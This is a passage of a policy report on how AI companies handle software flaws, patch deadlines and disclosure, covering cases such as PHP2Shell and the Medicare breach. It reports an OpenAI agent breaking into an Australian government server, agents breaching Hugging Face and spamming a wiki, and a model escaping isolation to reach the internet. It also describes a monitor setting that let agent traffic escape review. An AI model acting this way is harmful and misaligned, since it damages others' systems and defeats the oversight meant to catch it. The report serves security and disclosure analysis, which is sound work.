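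Beardsley's doubt seems reasonable, given Verizon's finding that organizations took a median of 43 days to fix a listed flaw completely. Delaying less important work will free some staff, but it won't make a manufacturer deliver a fix sooner. An agency may also have thousands of machines with the same flaw, so 1% of flaws may be much more than 1% of the work. The deadline is still useful for an AI company, if only because a company that can't meet it knows it needs a way to isolate the machines until they're fixed.

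### One flaw in an inference server

Suppose researchers announce a flaw in the program that receives requests for an AI model. Anyone on the internet can reach the server, and attackers can automate an attack that gives them total control. The flaw isn't yet in CISA's catalog. Under the directive, the company would have three days to install the fix and would not have to check for an earlier break-in.

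On the first day, the company takes the server off the public internet and lets a few trusted customers reach it over a private network. The deadline becomes 60 days because outsiders can no longer reach the server. On the fifth day, CISA adds the flaw to its catalog. The deadline returns to three days, and the company must check for a break-in, even though the server is still off the internet.

The company would be wise to make that check on the first day, because attackers could have entered before it isolated the server. If a state used the flaw to steal weights from one company and nobody noticed, the flaw might never be added to the catalog.

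The directive's deadlines also don't depend on what is on the machine. Suppose a flaw in a cluster's scheduler gives total control, but outsiders can't reach the scheduler, attackers can't automate the attack, and nobody has reported an attack. The fix could wait until the next upgrade, which may be months away on a busy training cluster. An insider, or an intruder already inside through another machine, could use the flaw to reach the weights long before then. An AI company should therefore add a fifth question, whether the machine gives access to the weights, and shorten the deadline if it does.

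### Dirty Frag

In late April 2026, security researcher Hyunwoo Kim privately reported two flaws in the Linux kernel, the core of the operating system. The flaws, together known as Dirty Frag, let someone who could already run programs on a machine take full control of it. Kim also sent fixes to a mailing list for Linux networking developers, according to Help Net Security's *Dirty Frag* (2026).

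On May 7, Kim sent the details to a private list for Linux distributors so they could prepare updates under embargo. An unrelated person published an exploit for one of the flaws the same day. Kim then published everything with the distributors' agreement. The Record reported that nobody knew who the other person was. That person may have found the flaw independently or worked it out from the fixes on the developers' list.

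Kim wrote that day that no patch or CVE number existed. The next morning, kernel maintainer Greg KH (2026) announced that one of the flaws had both. The other remained unpatched, and distributors were still rushing to prepare updates, as Infosecurity Magazine reported in *Rushed Patches Follow Broken Embargo on New Linux Kernel Vulnerabilities*.

The SANS Internet Storm Center warned that until Dirty Frag had a CVE number, security teams could not rely on automatic alerts and had to watch mailing lists and distributors' announcements. CISA's published answers wouldn't have helped either, since CISA provides them by CVE number. A company's emergency procedure therefore needs to let a person start it based on a report of a flaw that has no number yet.

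The unpatched flaw affected Linux's support for a protocol used by the AFS file system. A company that didn't use the protocol could have turned off that support while it waited for a fix. This would have been especially important on a training cluster where several teams run their own programs, since the attack could have started from any of them.

Within a week, companies had to deal with another kernel flaw. Solar Designer (2026), who posts to a public security mailing list, passed on Kim's finding that a change made on May 5 had accidentally activated the flaw. Engineers who had repaired Dirty Frag had to go back to the same machines. Any who had removed their temporary protections as soon as they installed the updates might have needed to restore those too.

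### PHP2Shell

PHP runs on about 70% of the websites whose programming language is known. PHP2Shell is a pair of flaws that could let an attacker run programs on a web server without logging in. A PHP developer found signs of one of them in 2024, while fixing another problem that an outside audit had uncovered. The security team considered several repairs, but each had drawbacks, such as breaking compatibility with existing software. The team worked by consensus and couldn't agree on one, and it knew of no practical attack, so the work repeatedly stalled.

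In *Today's PHP Security Release, and How We're Strengthening PHP Security* (2026), the PHP Foundation calls the delay a "structural failure" and says the team is changing its process so that a majority can decide. A company with half-yearly reviews would have had at least three chances to ask why a known flaw was still open.

On August 11, 2026, the security firm Calif and OpenAI separately reported the cause of that flaw. Wiz, a security company owned by Google, reported another way to attack it on August 24. With three groups aware of the problem, fixing it became the foundation's top priority. The PHP team planned to release the fix on October 22, but the news became public two days earlier.

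| Time (UTC) | Event |
|---|---|
| October 17 | Amazon's decoy servers record an attempt to exploit the flaws |
| October 20, about 15:00 | The flaws' CVE numbers start to circulate online |
| October 20, 19:30 | PHP announces the coming release and moves it to October 21 |
| October 20, about 20:00 | Calif mistakenly publishes a video of its exploit working |
| October 21, about 02:00 | Amazon records the first of a new series of attempts |
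| October 21, 03:59 | Fastly sees the first scanning tool named after PHP2Shell |
| October 21, about 05:00 | Cloudflare turns on protections for its customers |
| October 21, 07:41 | Chainguard publishes software containing the fix |
| October 21, 14:00 | PHP releases the fix to everyone |

Most of these times come from Fastly's *PHP2Shell*, which draws on the PHP Foundation's account. The Amazon entries come from Infosecurity Magazine's *PHP2Shell Exploitation Attempt Detected Four Days Before Disclosure*. Amazon couldn't establish how the October 17 attacker had learned of the flaws. A company that searched its logs only from the day of the leak would have missed such an attack.

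A consultant who helped spread the news said he hadn't known about the embargo. His contact had told him there wasn't one, and her own contact had told her the same, according to Tom's Hardware's *Consultant comes clean for sparking worldwide panic*. Anyone who shares an embargoed flaw should therefore put the terms and the release time in the message itself, so that anyone who forwards it passes them on too.

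PHP's warning gave administrators 18 and a half hours to prepare. As Help Net Security reported in *A critical PHP security release is coming today* (2026), the team withheld the technical details but told administrators to list every place they ran PHP and find out who was responsible for updating it. It also said it might release the fix sooner if attackers started using the flaws. Even so, many operators spent release day working out whether they used PHP and where to get the update, according to InfoQ's *PHP Patches Two Critical RCE Flaws That Were Already Under Attack* (2026). An AI company could do that work in advance by adding a list of the programs on each machine to its register.

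Attacks increased quickly after the release. Cloudflare, which filters and delivers traffic for many websites, counted thousands of attempts in the ten hours before the release, tens of thousands in the 45 minutes after it and hundreds of thousands within two hours. In Britain, 32 government services went offline, largely as a precaution while staff applied the updates, according to The Vanguard USA's *PHP2Shell*.

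About three weeks later, only a handful of break-ins had been confirmed, according to ITPro's *The PHP incident offers some important lessons for IT leaders*. Most involved firewalls whose management pages were open to the internet. Some experts thought the danger had been exaggerated, since the attack was harder to carry out on real websites than in a demonstration. But the low count is weak evidence that organizations overreacted, because the shutdowns and fast updates may have prevented break-ins, and others may still come to light.

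Many teams found it harder to confirm that they were safe than to install the update. Version numbers were unreliable, and outside scans missed vulnerable machines and flagged safe ones. Over a third of PHP websites used versions too old for an official fix, according to Protos' *Remotely exploitable PHP bug found on 70% of world’s websites*, although some distributors adapted the fix for those versions. An emergency procedure should therefore include a test that the fix worked and a plan to disconnect any machine that can't receive it.

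A related flaw soon turned up in the fully updated versions. PHP's *News Archive* (2026) recommends turning off the upload progress feature until the next regular release. The team had already suggested this as a temporary protection on October 21, so anyone who had kept the feature off since then was safe from the new flaw. Temporary protections are often worth keeping until reviewers have looked at them, even after a fix. In November, PHP fixed 18 numbered flaws, including some it considered as dangerous as PHP2Shell, according to Cybernews' *PHP releases emergency patches for critical remote code execution flaws*.

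### Whether to protect customers before the announcement

Cloudflare and Chainguard both acted before PHP released the fix. Cloudflare turned on filters that blocked suspicious requests to its customers' websites, including those of non-paying customers. Chainguard, which sells software packages with security fixes already included, had received the fix early so that it could prepare, and it published the repaired packages more than six hours before the agreed time.

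Fastly's *CVEs and Good Corporate Citizenship* argues against early filters, without naming the company it criticizes. Anyone can send requests to a protected website and see which ones it blocks. Attackers can work out the flaw from the blocked requests, then look for websites without the filter or for requests that get past it. Most other defenders have no fix at that point and may not know the flaw exists. Akamai's *TLP Is Not a Suggestion* makes a similar case for restraint and criticizes companies that use early access to win attention. Both companies compete with Cloudflare, so they have a commercial reason to object, but that doesn't make the technical argument wrong.

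Cloudflare's customers had no official fix to install that night, and attackers were already sending requests. The first tool named after PHP2Shell appeared in Fastly's records about an hour before Cloudflare's filters went live, so the filters can't have started the scanning. They may have helped later attackers improve their tools, but nobody has shown that they did. The argument for early filters is strong once attacks have begun, but much weaker while a flaw is still secret, because the filter may reveal it.

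Chainguard's decision is harder to defend. Its chief executive, Dan Lorenc, said he acted after talking to several researchers, made the fix available to everyone and immediately told the other participants. Barnes (2026) argues in *Chainguard Broke the php2shell Embargo* that the reports of attacks Lorenc relied on don't hold up. According to Mynavi News' *PHPの重大脆弱性、情報流出と修正版の先行公開で混乱* (2026), the PHP Foundation objected that attackers could study the repaired programs while most users had no fix.

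Amazon's records suggest that attacks had begun by then, though Amazon couldn't tell whether they would have worked on real systems. But the PHP team had already said it might release early if there were attacks, so Lorenc could have taken his evidence to them and asked for everyone to release together. An AI model can build an exploit from a fix in under an hour, so six hours is a long time to leave other users exposed.

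An AI company can avoid much of this conflict on its private networks. If the embargo's terms allow it, the company can install a filter there during the embargo without revealing anything to outsiders. At its public inference gateway, disabling a whole feature reveals less to attackers than a precise filter would, but customers lose the feature.

### Java4Shell

On November 17, 2026, Calif published its discovery of Java4Shell, a flaw in Java, early because news of it had leaked. The flaw could let attackers read a server's memory, and Calif had also used it to run programs on a server. Hackaday reports that Oracle and OpenJDK, which supply the most common versions of Java, released fixes that afternoon.

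The vendor released a fix quickly, but users still had a lot of work to do. The flaw was in Java itself rather than in an added library, so scanners that look for outdated libraries couldn't find it. Companies had to replace Java everywhere they used it, including in their container images, the templates from which containers start. If engineers updated a running container but not its image, the old version would return the next time the container started from that image.

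The flaw affected only certain versions of Java on recent Intel and AMD server chips, so servers with ARM processors were safe. A company could have narrowed its search quickly if its records listed each machine's processor type as well as its software. Companies that couldn't update at once could start Java with an option that disabled the vulnerable code.

The flaw also shows that CISA's deadlines can depend on whether an agency thinks attackers can automate an attack. Calif said each target needed its own custom setup, so an agency might reasonably have decided that attackers couldn't automate this one. In that case, the deadline would be 14 days if the flaw gave total control of a public server and wasn't in the catalog. It would fall to three days if attackers found a way to automate the attack.

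### OpenAI's five-stage plan

After the PHP response, OpenAI proposed a process for critical flaws in software that many products rely on. Help Net Security describes it in *AI-found bugs are expected to rise*:

1. The maintainers, researchers and technical partners confirm the flaw and build a fix. They also use advanced AI models to look for ways around the fix and for similar flaws.
2. Some affected organizations get early notice so they can prepare. For example, a distributor may adapt the fix for older versions, or a security company may write a filter.
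3. The responders bring in governments.
4. Once the plans for the fix and the announcement are settled, the maintainers tell more distributors, service providers and operators.
5. After the release, the responders publish guidance and help operators install the fix.

Who hears about a flaw early depends on how much an organization can do to protect others, how long it needs to prepare, and whether it can keep a secret. The maintainers make the final decision. Each organization receives only the information it needs, which may range from signs of an attack to a working exploit. The responders reconsider the schedule if the flaw leaks, if attackers use it, if a public fix reveals it, or if slow repairs put users at greater risk.

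PHP2Shell shows why the second and fourth stages are difficult. The flaws stayed private for ten weeks after the August 11 reports, then leaked two days before the planned release. Telling more organizations about a flaw can protect more people, but it also makes a leak more likely. OpenAI has asked maintainers and others how to balance these risks, how long flaws should stay private and how to repair old versions that no longer receive updates.

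It also asked whether governments or operators that have lost administrative access to machines they own or are authorized to manage should be allowed to use a flaw to repair them. This could help a company with a forgotten server. But the repair might crash the machine, and staff watching the logs could mistake it for an attack.

AI companies may both find flaws and run services that need the fixes. OpenAI helped find the PHP flaws and also runs a large service, so it may learn of a flaw long before other operators do. The plan would apply the same criteria to comparable organizations, but the maintainers would decide which ones are comparable.

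### Training runs, firmware and spare machines

Stopping a training run to install a fix is expensive, but the cost is easy to estimate. If a company uses 20,000 chips that cost $2 an hour each, and takes four hours to save the model, install the fix and restart, the lost time costs $160,000. It could avoid this cost by waiting ten days for the run to finish. But if the weights are worth $78 million, GPT-4's reported training cost, waiting is more expensive once it raises the chance of theft by more than about 0.2 percentage points. The company should probably stop the run for a flaw that attackers are already exploiting on a machine with access to the weights.

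Practicing restarts can reduce the lost time. Engineers who have never restarted a run of that size could take two days instead of four hours. Engineers should also test the fix on a small cluster first, because an update that changes calculation results could spoil the rest of the run without an obvious failure.

Firmware is harder to repair quickly, because engineers have to wait for the manufacturer's fix and usually can't switch to a second version with a feature flag. A faulty update might leave a chip unable to start, like the bricked devices Silvanovich describes. If an update disabled 1% of 20,000 chips, the company would have 200 to repair or replace. Engineers should cut off access to the vulnerable controller while they test the update on a few machines of each hardware type. If an intruder has already changed the firmware, the company may have to reinstall it with special equipment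 or replace the part.

Inference servers are easier to update in groups, provided there are spare ones. Suppose a service has 1,000 servers and each group takes two hours to update, reload and test. With 100 spare servers, engineers can finish in 20 hours. With 20, they need 100 hours, which is longer than CISA's three-day deadline. They would need at least 28 to meet it. A company that can't afford that many could limit each customer's use or suspend its free version during an emergency.

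An AI company that updates its servers in a hurry could take too many offline at once and overload the rest. Microsoft had a similar failure in November 2026. According to Hackaday, a fix Microsoft had installed in July contained an error that was worse on newer servers with more processor cores. Microsoft had tested the fix on smaller machines. The error caused no trouble until the company moved more traffic onto the newer servers while about 14% of their capacity was offline. As some servers failed, their traffic overloaded others, until more than 80% had stopped responding.

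OpenAI paused training and evaluation of its most capable models from September 20 to October 1, 2026, after a research model gained limited internet access, according to the company's *Managing frontier AI risk* (November 2026). The cause was a failure of isolation, not an outside attack, but an exploited flaw may require the same decision. Leaving 100,000 chips idle for 11 days would cost about $53 million at the same $2 an hour per chip, though the company could reduce that loss by using them for other work. The emergency led OpenAI to change its security practices permanently, and it now trains its most advanced models without live internet access.

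## What AI companies disclose, to whom and when

After an emergency or a half-yearly review, a company must decide which outsiders to tell what went wrong. The law leaves most of this decision to the company. It may have to report some breaches to the authorities, and it can usually redact what it publishes, but few rules cover when it should warn a supplier, a competitor or the public. AI companies and the US government made several such decisions in 2026, with mixed results.

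### The case for quiet repair

Attackers read security reports, so a company that describes an unfixed weakness gives them a place to start. They may also target any organization known to be searching for flaws. Project Glasswing, which Anthropic launched in April 2026, gave about 50 organizations access to Mythos Preview so that they could find flaws in important software. Quartz reported that the partners asked for confidentiality, partly because they feared that publicity would make them targets.

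Keeping a flaw private doesn't help against attackers who already know about it, though. Google says in *Expanding Transparency* that it receives 15 times as many duplicate reports of flaws as it did in 2023. The total number of reports has probably grown too, so the figure doesn't measure how often flaws are rediscovered, but a company can no longer assume that nobody else has found a flaw it is keeping private. Secrecy gives the company some time to fix the flaw, which helps little if nobody is working on the fix.

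Some weaknesses take years to remove, and publishing them early could leave systems exposed until then. On December 2, 2026, the National Security Agency (NSA), which protects the US government's most sensitive systems, warned that some security hardware may be impossible to update after purchase, according to MeriTalk's *NSA Urges Immediate Post-Quantum Acceleration for National Security Systems*. Owners would have to replace that hardware, but they can't plan for it if nobody tells them it is weak. Weaknesses are also hard to keep secret for years, especially if many people know about them.

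Confidentiality can also help a company learn about its own failures. An engineer who expects to read about a mistake in the newspaper may decide not to report it. Lawsuits can also discourage people from recording failures. *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (Charnock, Williams and colleagues, 2026) mentions a US court that ordered the bank Capital One to hand over a security consultant's report on a breach. After such a ruling, a company may ask its investigators to write less down. A company can protect the engineer by disclosing the failure without the engineer's name. The legal risk is harder to remove, and legislators may have to offer some protection to companies that report promptly.

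### The case for openness

When a company doesn't publish its flaws, outsiders can't tell whether it repaired a weakness in a day or left it open for a year. Publication makes neglect easier to see. In *The Anthropic Glasswing Receipts Are Starting to Trickle In*, Garrity (2026) noted that Anthropic had not updated its ledger of flaws from May 22 until about the start of September, a gap he could notice only because the ledger was public.

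A company could answer that an auditor reading the records in private would catch the same neglect. Public counts can also make the companies that search hardest look worse, since a company that never tests its alarms won't find any broken ones to report. Publishing repair times along with the number of weaknesses found would make the comparison fairer.

Other organizations may have the same weakness. In May 2026, Josh Gottheimer, a Democratic member of the US House of Representatives, wrote to Anthropic's chief executive that "no entity should be contractually restricted from warning others" about urgent cyber risks. A company can warn these organizations privately, which keeps the details from most attackers. But nobody has a complete list of who runs a widely used program, so private warnings will miss some organizations that need them.

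Finally, the public bears part of the risk. If thieves used a stolen model to attack hospitals, patients would suffer from a security decision they had no part in. This is a fairly strong argument for publishing how many serious weaknesses are overdue for repair and whether an outsider has checked the figure. Voters and customers could act on that information, and it wouldn't show attackers where to look. The argument is weaker for technical details such as firewall settings, because patients can't use them.

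### Four kinds of finding

The balance between secrecy and disclosure depends on what the reviewers have found. If the flaw is in another company's product, they should keep it private only until a deadline like those Project Zero and Anthropic set. After that, secrecy is likely to harm the vendor's other customers more than disclosure would.

A company can disclose a flaw in a service it hosts soon after fixing it. Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026), a progress report from May 22, shows how much faster companies can repair their own code. In three weeks, business customers using one of Anthropic's security tools fixed more than 2,100 flaws. Open-source maintainers had fixed 75 of the 530 severe flaws that Anthropic had reported to them. The two counts cover different kinds of flaws, but Anthropic attributes the gap largely to the businesses repairing their own code. Engineers should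 check whether they have made the same mistake elsewhere before disclosing a flaw, but after that they have little reason to wait.

The case for openness is strong when a practice is missing or has failed, because neglect is often the cause. But the company also depends on its staff to report such failures. After the repair, it can publish what the failure was and how long it lasted, without naming the people or systems involved.

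When a design weakness takes years to remove, the company has to warn the people who must replace the equipment early, and keep that warning separate from the details that would help an attacker.

### Project Glasswing and flaws that others share

At first, Glasswing partners had to keep their findings inside the program. A bank that found a flaw in widely used software could tell Anthropic, but it couldn't warn a smaller bank that used the same software and wasn't in the program. Anthropic changed the terms in May 2026, amid pressure from lawmakers and others who argued that restricting the findings could put smaller organizations at a disadvantage.

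Partners may now share findings, tools and code with other companies' security teams, industry bodies, regulators, open-source maintainers, the press and the public. They must still allow time for repairs and withhold details that attackers could use. The Next Web's *Project Glasswing partners can now share Mythos findings beyond the programme* notes that the partners still learn about flaws before everyone else. Each partner also decides whether to share, so a small bank's protection may depend on whether a large one contacts it. Some large American banks had been passing findings to community and regional banks.

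Anthropic published mostly totals and a few examples, because full details of unfixed flaws would have put users at risk. In *Anthropic's Project Glasswing Update*, the security expert Schneier objected that almost none of the flaws had been fixed, that something about the data seemed "fishy" and that Anthropic was asking people to trust it. Anthropic had explained the low number of repairs by saying that many maintainers were still early in the 90-day period, some had fixed flaws without announcing it, and others had more reports than they could handle. Several maintainers had asked Anthropic to slow down.

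Later figures support the last explanation best. Maintainers had fixed 14% of the severe flaws by late May and 12% of all reported flaws by early November. If they had mainly needed more time, the share should have risen, although new reports kept arriving and lowered it. Outsiders could work this out from totals alone, which is a good reason to publish totals while the details are still secret. But totals can't resolve Schneier's doubt about whether the flaws are as serious as Anthropic believes, so someone independent has to examine them.

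### A warning without details: encryption

In a joint statement on December 5, 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic disclosed that each had separately found, while testing unreleased models, weaknesses in the mathematics behind some of the encryption that protects the internet. Encryption depends on mathematical problems that are too hard for an eavesdropper to solve. The companies had reported the weaknesses to the US government and consulted it about what to publish and when. They are keeping their methods and the exact dates of discovery secret, and have restricted access to the findings.

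Quiet repair was never possible here because banks, hospitals and device makers all have to replace their own encryption with newer "post-quantum" standards, which rest on different mathematics. Waiting also does permanent damage. The NSA warned that adversaries are already collecting encrypted data to read later, according to CBS News' *NSA urges agencies to strengthen defenses*. If a spy copies a hospital's encrypted records today and learns to decrypt them in 2029, an upgrade in 2028 won't protect those patients.

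The public warnings were confusing. On December 2, the NSA called the AI companies' discoveries a "significant threat", but in a separate statement that day, the NSA and two other government offices said that recent advances in AI did "not present an immediate and widespread threat". Both could be true, since a serious weakness may take years to become a practical attack, but readers couldn't judge how many. Two days earlier, Anthropic had added to the speculation by publishing an unrelated theoretical attack on the mathematics behind two of the new standards. According to The Straits Times' *‘Do not ignore this’*, Cloudflare's chief executive wrote that the company had been briefed and couldn't yet give all the details. Companies that hadn't been briefed had to decide how much to spend based on his word and the government's.

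The NSA gave owners of national security systems advice they could follow without knowing the attack. It told them to list where they use vulnerable encryption, isolate and monitor what they can't yet repair, and buy equipment that supports the new standards.

OpenAI and Anthropic plan to finish upgrading their own systems in the first half of 2027. American and British authorities want everyone to upgrade by the start of 2031, according to WPXI's *AI models from Anthropic and OpenAI found weaknesses*. Other organizations could therefore remain exposed for three and a half years after the two companies have upgraded. Over the four years to 2031, the chance that someone else rediscovers a given weakness would be about 21% at the lower of the two 2017 estimates and 59% at a rate of 20% a year. The real chance may well be higher, because the two companies found weaknesses within months of each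 other, though they haven't said whether these were the same ones, and other researchers now know that a search can succeed.

Withholding the methods still seems right while so many systems depend on the old encryption. The companies argue that their testing gives defenders time to act, but that depends on defenders believing the warning. The warning would be more credible if the companies let a few independent cryptographers examine the results in confidence and report how urgent the upgrade is. The companies have also set no date for publishing the methods. They could at least tie publication to the progress of the upgrade.

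### The Medicare breach

In June 2026, OpenAI asked an internal AI agent to research medical spending. The agent lacked the usual safeguards of OpenAI's public models. After failing to get non-public data from one Australian agency, it turned to a statistics website for Medicare, the country's public health insurance. It got the server to run commands without an account or password, then read internal program files and settings and created a small test file. OpenAI found no sign that the agent had reached patients' records.

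| Date in Australia | Event |
|---|---|
| June 19 | The agent breaks into the website |
| By August 12 | OpenAI's security team records the breach during a review of past agent activity |
| September 10 | OpenAI emails an inbox for security tips from the public |
| September 11 | Staff at Services Australia, which runs the website, see the email about 36 hours later |
| September 15 | They confirm the flaw |
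| September 19 | The prime minister's office learns of the breach |
| September 24 | Prime Minister Anthony Albanese announces it |

Most of these dates come from government emails described in Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026). OpenAI attributed the month between its discovery and the email to "validating and investigating the facts", according to ITPro's *Australian prime minister says OpenAI took ‘way too long’*. A careful company does need to check the facts before it reports what looks like a crime to a government, but only Services Australia could fix the flaw, and it didn't know the flaw existed. OpenAI's silence can't count as quiet repair because it left the server open to anyone else who found the same route.

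OpenAI could have sent a short warning in August, marked as unconfirmed, and continued investigating. Phoning the agency's head of security instead of emailing would have saved at least a day and a half. The Australian government caused some of the later delay, since the prime minister's office didn't hear about the email until nine days after it was sent. Associated Press' *OpenAI’s breach of Australian health department website prompts rebuke from Albanese* reports that officials weren't confident they understood what the agent had done until a technical briefing on September 22. The government closed the website and moved the data to more secure systems.

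How a company classifies an incident can affect how quickly it discloses it. In July, OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, which hosts AI models. OpenAI handled that as an ordinary security incident and disclosed it quickly, according to SiliconANGLE. When its agents filled a dormant wiki with posts, OpenAI treated this as another example of misbehavior it had already described in its research, and published nothing about it at the time. Anthropic, Meta and the Chinese company Moonshot AI also reported incidents months late, according to The Indian Express' *OpenAI discloses new AI misalignment incidents*.

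On September 16, OpenAI's *Our framework for reporting model misalignment* announced a voluntary process for reporting behavior that departs from a model's goals, instructions or safety limits. Any employee can flag a case. Gulf News' *OpenAI launches framework to report unexpected AI model behaviour* describes a target of six business days for publishing simple cases and 12 for those that need a little more investigation. Complex cases have no fixed date. According to Varghese in *OpenAI plans regular reports on unexpected AI behavior*, the Hugging Face breach would have been a complex case. The Medicare breach probably would have been one too. Cases without a deadline are therefore the most likely to involve outside victims. A separate deadline for warning victims privately would solve this, however long the public report takes.

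The EU Code of Practice gives a company five days after learning of a serious cybersecurity breach to report it to the authorities, and 15 days for serious harm to health, rights, property or the environment. The Next Web's *OpenAI confirms the wiki incident and promises a disclosure framework within weeks* notes that these reports don't go to the public, and that misbehavior causing no measurable harm, such as the wiki posts, may not fit either category. If the five-day rule had applied in Australia, officials would have heard about the Medicare breach by mid-August.

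OpenAI and Anthropic told Australia's parliament that reporting breaches was voluntary and that they would welcome a legal duty to do so, according to CNA's *Australia to mandate AI breach reporting, create regulator after OpenAI breach*. The government plans to introduce this duty in 2027. HeadTopics' *Australia to introduce mandatory AI safety standards and criminal penalties* says companies that report on time should receive some protection from penalties, which would reduce the legal risk that makes companies stay quiet. The government hasn't yet decided how many days companies will have to report.

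### Google's automatic publication

Google has a fairly open policy for flaws in its own systems. It pays outside researchers who report them, and from early 2027 it will automatically publish reports that are submitted on or after December 1, 2026 and earn $10,000 or more. It will wait at least 30 days after the fix and seven days after telling the researcher about the reward. Researchers can stay anonymous and suggest edits, for example to remove sensitive data. Some reports about unreleased products are exempt. Google hopes researchers and AI agents will learn from the published reports how to find more flaws.

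Attackers can learn from them too, but Google will already have blocked that route of attack. The 30 days also give its engineers time to look for similar mistakes.

The policy is less useful against slow repairs because the waiting period starts only when a flaw is fixed. If Google took two years to fix a flaw, the report would stay off the list for at least two years. Project Zero starts its waiting period when it reports a flaw to the vendor, which puts more pressure on slow vendors. Google also decides the size of each reward, and therefore which reports qualify for the list. Researchers can still publish their own findings after giving reasonable notice, so Google can't easily keep those secret. The policy doesn't cover flaws that Google's staff find in an internal review, and nobody outside the company could publish those.

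### The unpublished White House framework

Governments can also keep too much secret. In June 2026, President Trump ordered federal agencies to create a voluntary framework for testing the hacking abilities of advanced models up to 30 days before their wider release. The White House finished the framework on time but didn't publish it, and the benchmark used to decide which models it covers is classified. Campus Technology's *White House Intros Classified Cybersecurity Review for Frontier AI Models* acknowledges that detailed hacking tests could help attackers evaluate or improve their own systems.

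There is good reason to keep the test questions secret, but not the names of the agencies in charge or a developer's right to appeal. Five Democratic senators asked for that kind of information on August 3. They wanted an unclassified answer within 30 days, with a classified annex if necessary, and warned that unpredictable rules could push customers toward Chinese models. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google had reportedly commented on a draft, so the largest developers knew more about the rules than smaller competitors that might have to follow them. Customers who hear that a model has been through government testing won't know what it had to do to pass.

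Secrecy with no end date can also last longer than any security reason for it. In October 2024, about 40 researchers at a NIST exercise found 139 new ways around the safeguards of several AI systems. The completed study was still unpublished the following year, according to The Decoder's *Political pressure reportedly kept a major AI vulnerability study under wraps*, and NIST declined to comment. Outsiders had no stated reason or release date, so they couldn't tell whether the delay protected anyone.

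### Sharing among AI companies

Companies can tell one another about weaknesses they can't publish. Members of the Frontier Model Forum have signed a voluntary agreement to confidentially exchange information about flaws in AI models, attempts to break into or manipulate them, and dangerous abilities such as help with biological weapons. According to the Forum's *Progress Update*, members have shared security flaws and collections of jailbreaks, which are prompts that get past a model's safeguards. The legal arrangements protect trade secrets and keep the exchange within competition law.

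The agreement is useful when several companies may have the same failed security practice. If one company discovers that its limit on outgoing data doesn't cover the management network, it can tell the others, and they can check theirs the same day. But the agreement concentrates on AI models, and it is less clear whether members would use it to report an ordinary mistake in a server room. The first company to report a flaw also admits a weakness to its competitors.

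The Forum gives examples of what its members share but no count of warnings or repairs, so outsiders can verify very little about how well the exchange works. Members could mislead one another by sharing flaws they have already fixed and withholding embarrassing ones. Companies outside the Forum may learn nothing, although it plans to try sharing with other leading AI developers first and to build channels with governments.

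### Audits with access to private information

An auditor can check a company's claims rather than just repeat them. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) proposes that independent auditors examine a developer's models, computing, internal records and staff. Information security would be one of four areas they cover. The most sensitive material could stay on the company's premises, where only part of the audit team would see it. The paper also defines four AI Assurance Levels (AALs) for how much confidence an audit deserves. The last column below is an inference from the paper's descriptions of these levels.

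| Level | What auditors can do | Possible now? | Who could still be misled |
|---|---|---|---|
| AAL-1 | Assess mainly a particular system, relying heavily on what the company provides | Yes; it matches the best current practice | Readers who think the result covers the whole company |
| AAL-2 | See more private information, rely less on the company's statements and assess company-wide risks | A near-term goal for the leading developers | Auditors, if the company deliberately hides evidence |
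| AAL-3 | Take less for granted and examine more of the company | Not yet | Auditors, if the company deceives them skillfully enough |
| AAL-4 | Rule out any deception that would matter to the result | Not yet | Readers of an old or heavily redacted report |

Suppose a company has left a copy of its weights on a poorly guarded server. An AAL-1 auditor who examines the main storage system may never learn that the server exists. An AAL-2 auditor might find it through purchase records or an interview, but probably not if managers had agreed to hide it. The public should therefore know an audit's level as well as its result.

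An accurate result can also go out of date within days. Brundage and colleagues want each finding to state its assumptions and expire when any of those assumptions stops being true. If an auditor approves a company's limit on outgoing data and the company opens a new connection a week later, the approval should lapse until someone has checked the connection.

Boards and executives, and in some cases regulators, would receive the full report, while the public would get a summary or a redacted version. Readers would then have to trust that the auditor is independent, which is doubtful if the company chooses and pays the auditor. Brundage and colleagues suggest disclosing financial ties, requiring waiting periods before people move between auditors and AI companies, and creating a body to oversee the auditors. They also want research into other ways of paying for audits.

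### Assessors inside the company

An embedded assessor works inside the company with roughly the access of an employee. In March 2026, one METR researcher spent three weeks attacking part of the system Anthropic uses to monitor its own AI agents, and found several vulnerabilities the company hadn't known about. In one, changing a single setting caused the system to misclassify the agents' traffic, so that traffic was much less likely to be monitored. METR thought an outsider without specific knowledge of Anthropic's infrastructure would have found this very hard to notice.

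METR and the AI safety group Redwood Research then spent six days at OpenAI in July and August investigating the Hugging Face breach. They could ask staff how OpenAI had compiled its data, and they obtained more complete records when the first set proved limited. But they couldn't question the model involved or directly examine the relevant infrastructure data. They had so much material that they had to leave much of the analysis to AI agents, which were often unreliable.

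Such short visits can easily miss flaws. Suppose a company has 300 security practices, ten of which are broken, and an assessor tests 15 chosen at random in three weeks. The chance of finding at least one broken practice is about 41%. If the company chose the 15, the result would be even less informative. Charnock and colleagues want continuous assessments partly for this reason, and the chief executives of Anthropic and OpenAI have promised to host embedded assessors. But the two trials examined AI agents, and Charnock and colleagues leave the protection of model weights for later.

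Assessors who work on site can use the company's own computers in a supervised room, which can be safer than sending them passwords and files over the internet. They may still overhear trade secrets. Charnock and colleagues suggest limiting what assessors can take away and requiring a waiting period before they join a competitor.

They also recommend a detailed public report at least every three months. The company could remove sensitive information, but the assessors would keep editorial control and state whether the omissions affect the conclusions. If the company doesn't deal with a serious problem, the assessors would take it to the board or another oversight body and, if that failed, eventually to the government.

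Charnock and colleagues also mention that a contract could let the company withdraw before publication. This would seriously weaken the arrangement, since the public might read only the reports that companies liked. A company that insists on this right should at least have to announce any withdrawal.

### A schedule for each audience

The schedule below draws on these cases and proposals. No company or government has adopted it, and several of the dates are judgment calls. The five days for governments come from the EU Code. The seven days for peers come from the limit that Project Zero and Anthropic normally apply to flaws under attack. The quarterly date for auditors follows the proposal for embedded assessments, and the 30 days after repair follow Google's policy. The one-day warning is a response to the Medicare case.

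Organizations that can repair a weakness, or protect themselves from it, should hear about it soon after it is discovered. Others can usually wait until it is repaired. But a company could postpone publication forever by never finishing the repair, so there is also a final deadline for telling peers and the public, counted from the date of discovery. If the flaw is in another company's product, the disclosure deadline agreed with that vendor replaces the dates for peers and the public. Details such as which systems are exposed can stay in the company's private annex throughout.

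| Audience | Before repair | After repair | Latest date |
|---|---|---|---|
| Affected parties, such as the owner of a breached system or the vendor of a flawed product | That they are affected, how to protect themselves and whom to call; technical details if they must make the repair | What an intruder reached and how the company closed the route | Warning one day after good evidence, even if unconfirmed; full account 30 days after repair |
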